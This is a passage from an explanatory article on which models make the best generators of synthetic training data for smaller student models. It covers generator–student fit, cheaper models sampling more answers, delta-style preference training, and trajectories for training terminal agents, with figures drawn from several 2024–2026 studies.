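| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% |

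Kim and colleagues found no strong correlation between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to generate training data. The clearest case of a weaker model producing better data was in generating new coding tasks, where data from the smallest Llama recovered 55.7% of the performance gap, compared with 23.4% for Claude and 12.6% for the largest Llama.

But when the generators only had to answer existing tasks, their order in the table matched their benchmark scores exactly. The mismatch appeared when they also had to invent or rewrite tasks, which is a separate ability. Averaged over all three jobs, the correlation between benchmark score and gap recovered is about 0.5. With only six generators, that could be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

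The researchers then looked for properties of the data that would predict a student's gain. They had models rate the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the responses, and they measured how varied both were. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a response is more predictable to the untrained student. For a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to a task $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right).$$

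These measures and the generators' benchmark scores together explained about a third of the variation in students' gains, so most of what makes data useful remains unexplained. Benchmark scores alone explained less than a tenth. The paper's 93.4% figure describes how well five combined measures summarize the properties of the data, not how well they predict gains.

### Does the generator have to suit the student?

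In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had twenty models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. Larger generators often produced worse training data than smaller ones from the same family. Answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 produced better models than those from the 27-billion-parameter version in almost every case, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better generator than Llama 3.1 405B.

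Xu and colleagues explain this by how well the generator suits the student, and compare a poor match to giving a primary school pupil a college textbook. If an answer skips steps the student can't do, the student can only memorize the result or learn to guess. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly describes small students learning more from a weaker model's shorter reasoning than from a leading model's long reasoning.

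To predict which generator would work best, the researchers combined quality and fit in one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}.$$

Here $r$ is the average rating that a separate model gives the answers, and $L$ is the student's log loss on those answers before training, which is higher when they are less predictable to the student. The constant $\beta$, which controls how much the loss affects the score, is set to 3. Suppose one generator's answers have a rating of 10 and a loss of 1, while another's have a rating of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The scores are 2.50 and 2.65, so the second generator should be the better choice despite its lower rating.

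The score predicted the ranking of generators well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889, but the best rating model reached 0.871 without adjusting for fit. This small difference is weak evidence that fit matters much beyond quality. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 provides better evidence, because it learned more from its own instruction-tuned version than from any other generator. Quality still mattered when the generator stayed the same. One student scored 13.9 after training on the best of five answers to each instruction and 12.0 after training on the worst.

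The students' test scores also came from GPT judges that compared answers, so style may have affected the rankings, as it did in the imitation study. In a separate comparison, a student trained on GPT-4's answers scored 5.7, while one trained on answers from Qwen2.5-72B scored 16.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges gave the first student lower scores because training on GPT-4's answers had made its own answers shorter.

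Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, extended the question to Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They used ten generators to produce over 1.4 million examples and trained 240 student models on the data. They then scored each generator on a combination of its data's quality and its students' gains. Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 0.73. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14, below the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's 0.47.

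Neither a generator's size nor its benchmark scores significantly predicted these results, but the estimate for benchmark scores was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Within families, though, larger models did better, with scores rising from 0.47 to 0.60 to 0.73 for Gemma and from −0.36 to 0.14 for Llama. Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so the advantage of medium-sized generators may not be general.

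A generator's skill can also vary by language. Command A, a model from Cohere, was the best generator for Japanese and the second worst for Arabic. In tests with three of the generators, inventing new tasks worked best in German, but answering existing prompts or translating English ones worked better in Arabic and Indonesian. When nothing else is known, the researchers recommend a generator from the student's own family that is good at the language. Such a generator ranked first or second for three of the four base models tested.

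A developer can use more than one generator. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that training on answers from four models reduced the variety of a student model's output less than training on answers from one. Students trained on the mixture also predicted human-written text better. Mixing generators might help keep role-play characters from becoming alike.

### More answers from a cheaper model

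A weaker generator can also be the better choice because it produces more data with the same amount of computation. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a 9-billion-parameter model can write three answers with the computation a 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared two Gemma 2 models of these sizes on competition math and kept only solutions with the correct final answer.

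The smaller model got three attempts at each problem for every one the larger model got. It solved 11% more of the problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. More of its solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, with a difference of 7% in a human check of 50 solutions from each model. Even so, a separate 7-billion-parameter student did 6% better in relative terms when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on the larger model's. The larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, also did 5.8% better when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on its own.

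The smaller model's advantage came from writing more solutions. When both models wrote the same number, the larger one's data was better. Checking solutions against known answers also helped the smaller model by removing most of its mistakes. Without this check, the larger Gemma's data was slightly better, whether the solutions were unfiltered or judged by a model.

Google's cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash produced better training data than Gemini 1.5 Pro, even without known answers to check solutions against, but Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro. Flash's data was also better for training models to follow general instructions. That experiment measured how well the trained models met explicit requirements, such as a required format, so it doesn't show whether Flash or Pro would write better stories.

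Long tasks can reverse the advantage. If a weak and a strong generator complete each step with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_s$, and an attempt costs $c_w$ and $c_s$, the simple formula $p^H$ implies that the weak one produces more correct examples for the money only if

$$\left(\frac{p_w}{p_s}\right)^H > \frac{c_w}{c_s}.$$

Suppose a strong generator gets 99% of steps right, a weak one gets 98% right, and the weak one costs a third as much per attempt. On a 10-step task, they succeed in 90% and 82% of attempts, so the weak generator produces more successes per dollar. That advantage disappears at about 108 steps. At 500 steps, the strong generator is about 160 times as likely to succeed, far more than enough to justify its higher price. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that errors at different steps are independent, which isn't exactly true in practice.

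### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Weak answers can also be useful in preference training, the method used in the logic-puzzle experiments, where a student learns to favor one answer over another. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this can improve a student even if neither answer is better than its own.

The first experiment used a task where quality was easy to measure by counting the bold headings in an answer. The student model was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

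| Training | Average number of headings afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Copying moved the student toward three headings. Preference training taught it that more headings were better, and it went far beyond both examples.

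The same idea worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which averaged 45.8. No model judged the individual pairs. The Llama's average rose to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with the developers' own preference data, which used much larger generators and GPT-4o as judge.

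In a separate experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B to copy answers from older, weaker models lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the model to prefer those answers over even weaker ones raised the average to 64.5.

The researchers prove why this can work for a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal classifier's direction, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the directions of the better and worse generators, all with length 1. Their agreement with the ideal is $\alpha_c = \theta_c \cdot \theta^*$ and $\alpha_r = \theta_r \cdot \theta^*$. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the two generators, and

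$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0.$$

If the generators' agreements with the ideal are 0.5 and 0.3, the difference between the generators still points partly toward the ideal, even for a student whose own agreement is 0.8. That difference also contains the generators' errors, but in a classifier with many parameters, those errors are unlikely to line up with the student's, so a limited amount of training usually helps more than it harms.

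Training a student to prefer clearly better answers doesn't always improve it. The 8-billion-parameter student got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter versions. The training lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned to avoid good behavior. When the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, the student gained only 2.1 points.

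For role-play, a developer could train the student to prefer replies written with a reminder of the character over replies written without one. The preferred replies would only have to be better on average. But preference training can exaggerate any consistent difference between the two, as the 81 headings show. If the reminder also made the character repeat her biography, the student might learn to do that constantly.

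### Do these results apply to long tasks?

AgoraBench and the studies by Xu, Miranda, Bansal and Geng all used short tasks, such as math problems, small programs and ordinary requests. Agent experiments come closer to long, hard tasks. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models solve the same computer tasks and kept about 8,100 successful runs from each. The table shows how the generators and their students scored on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

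| Generator | Own score | Average turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the strongest agent, but the student models trained on its data performed worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how visibly each generator checked its environment. DeepSeek often read a file before changing it and tested the result afterward, while Claude tended to make the right change directly. A student that copies Claude's approach but lacks its knowledge will often change the wrong thing.

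Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers stopped training the student to produce DeepSeek's inspection steps, but left those steps visible in the runs, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. When they told Claude to inspect everything before acting, its student's score rose to 19.5%. A better prompt can therefore improve a strong generator's data a lot.

The runs averaged only four to seven turns, though, and the comparison included only tasks that all four models had solved. This removed a strong generator's main advantage, its ability to solve tasks the others can't. Raoof and colleagues experimented with software and terminal tasks that they describe as long-horizon, and also found that the strongest agent isn't necessarily the best teacher. The choice of tasks made a larger difference than the choice of teacher. Across 95 task sources, students' scores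 on a sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%.

These studies mostly compare generators that can already do the tasks reasonably well, whereas LongAlign described a problem with tasks that the available models did badly. A weaker generator that explains its steps can produce better training data than a stronger one for a 7-turn repair, but its explanations don't help with a 500-step task it never completes.

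The fit between the training data and the student may matter more on long tasks. A student that copies a stronger agent's runs will eventually make a mistake the stronger agent wouldn't have made, and then face a situation that its training data doesn't cover. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that this mismatch compounds over long runs. Consistent with this, Dang and colleagues found that students learned more from continuations to which they already assigned high probability.

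One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task and the stronger model scores the student's actions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a shift in attention from collecting more of the stronger model's runs to this kind of guidance. The stronger model can provide it without completing all 500 steps itself, but must be able to recognize a good next step at step 400, after a history full of the student's mistakes.
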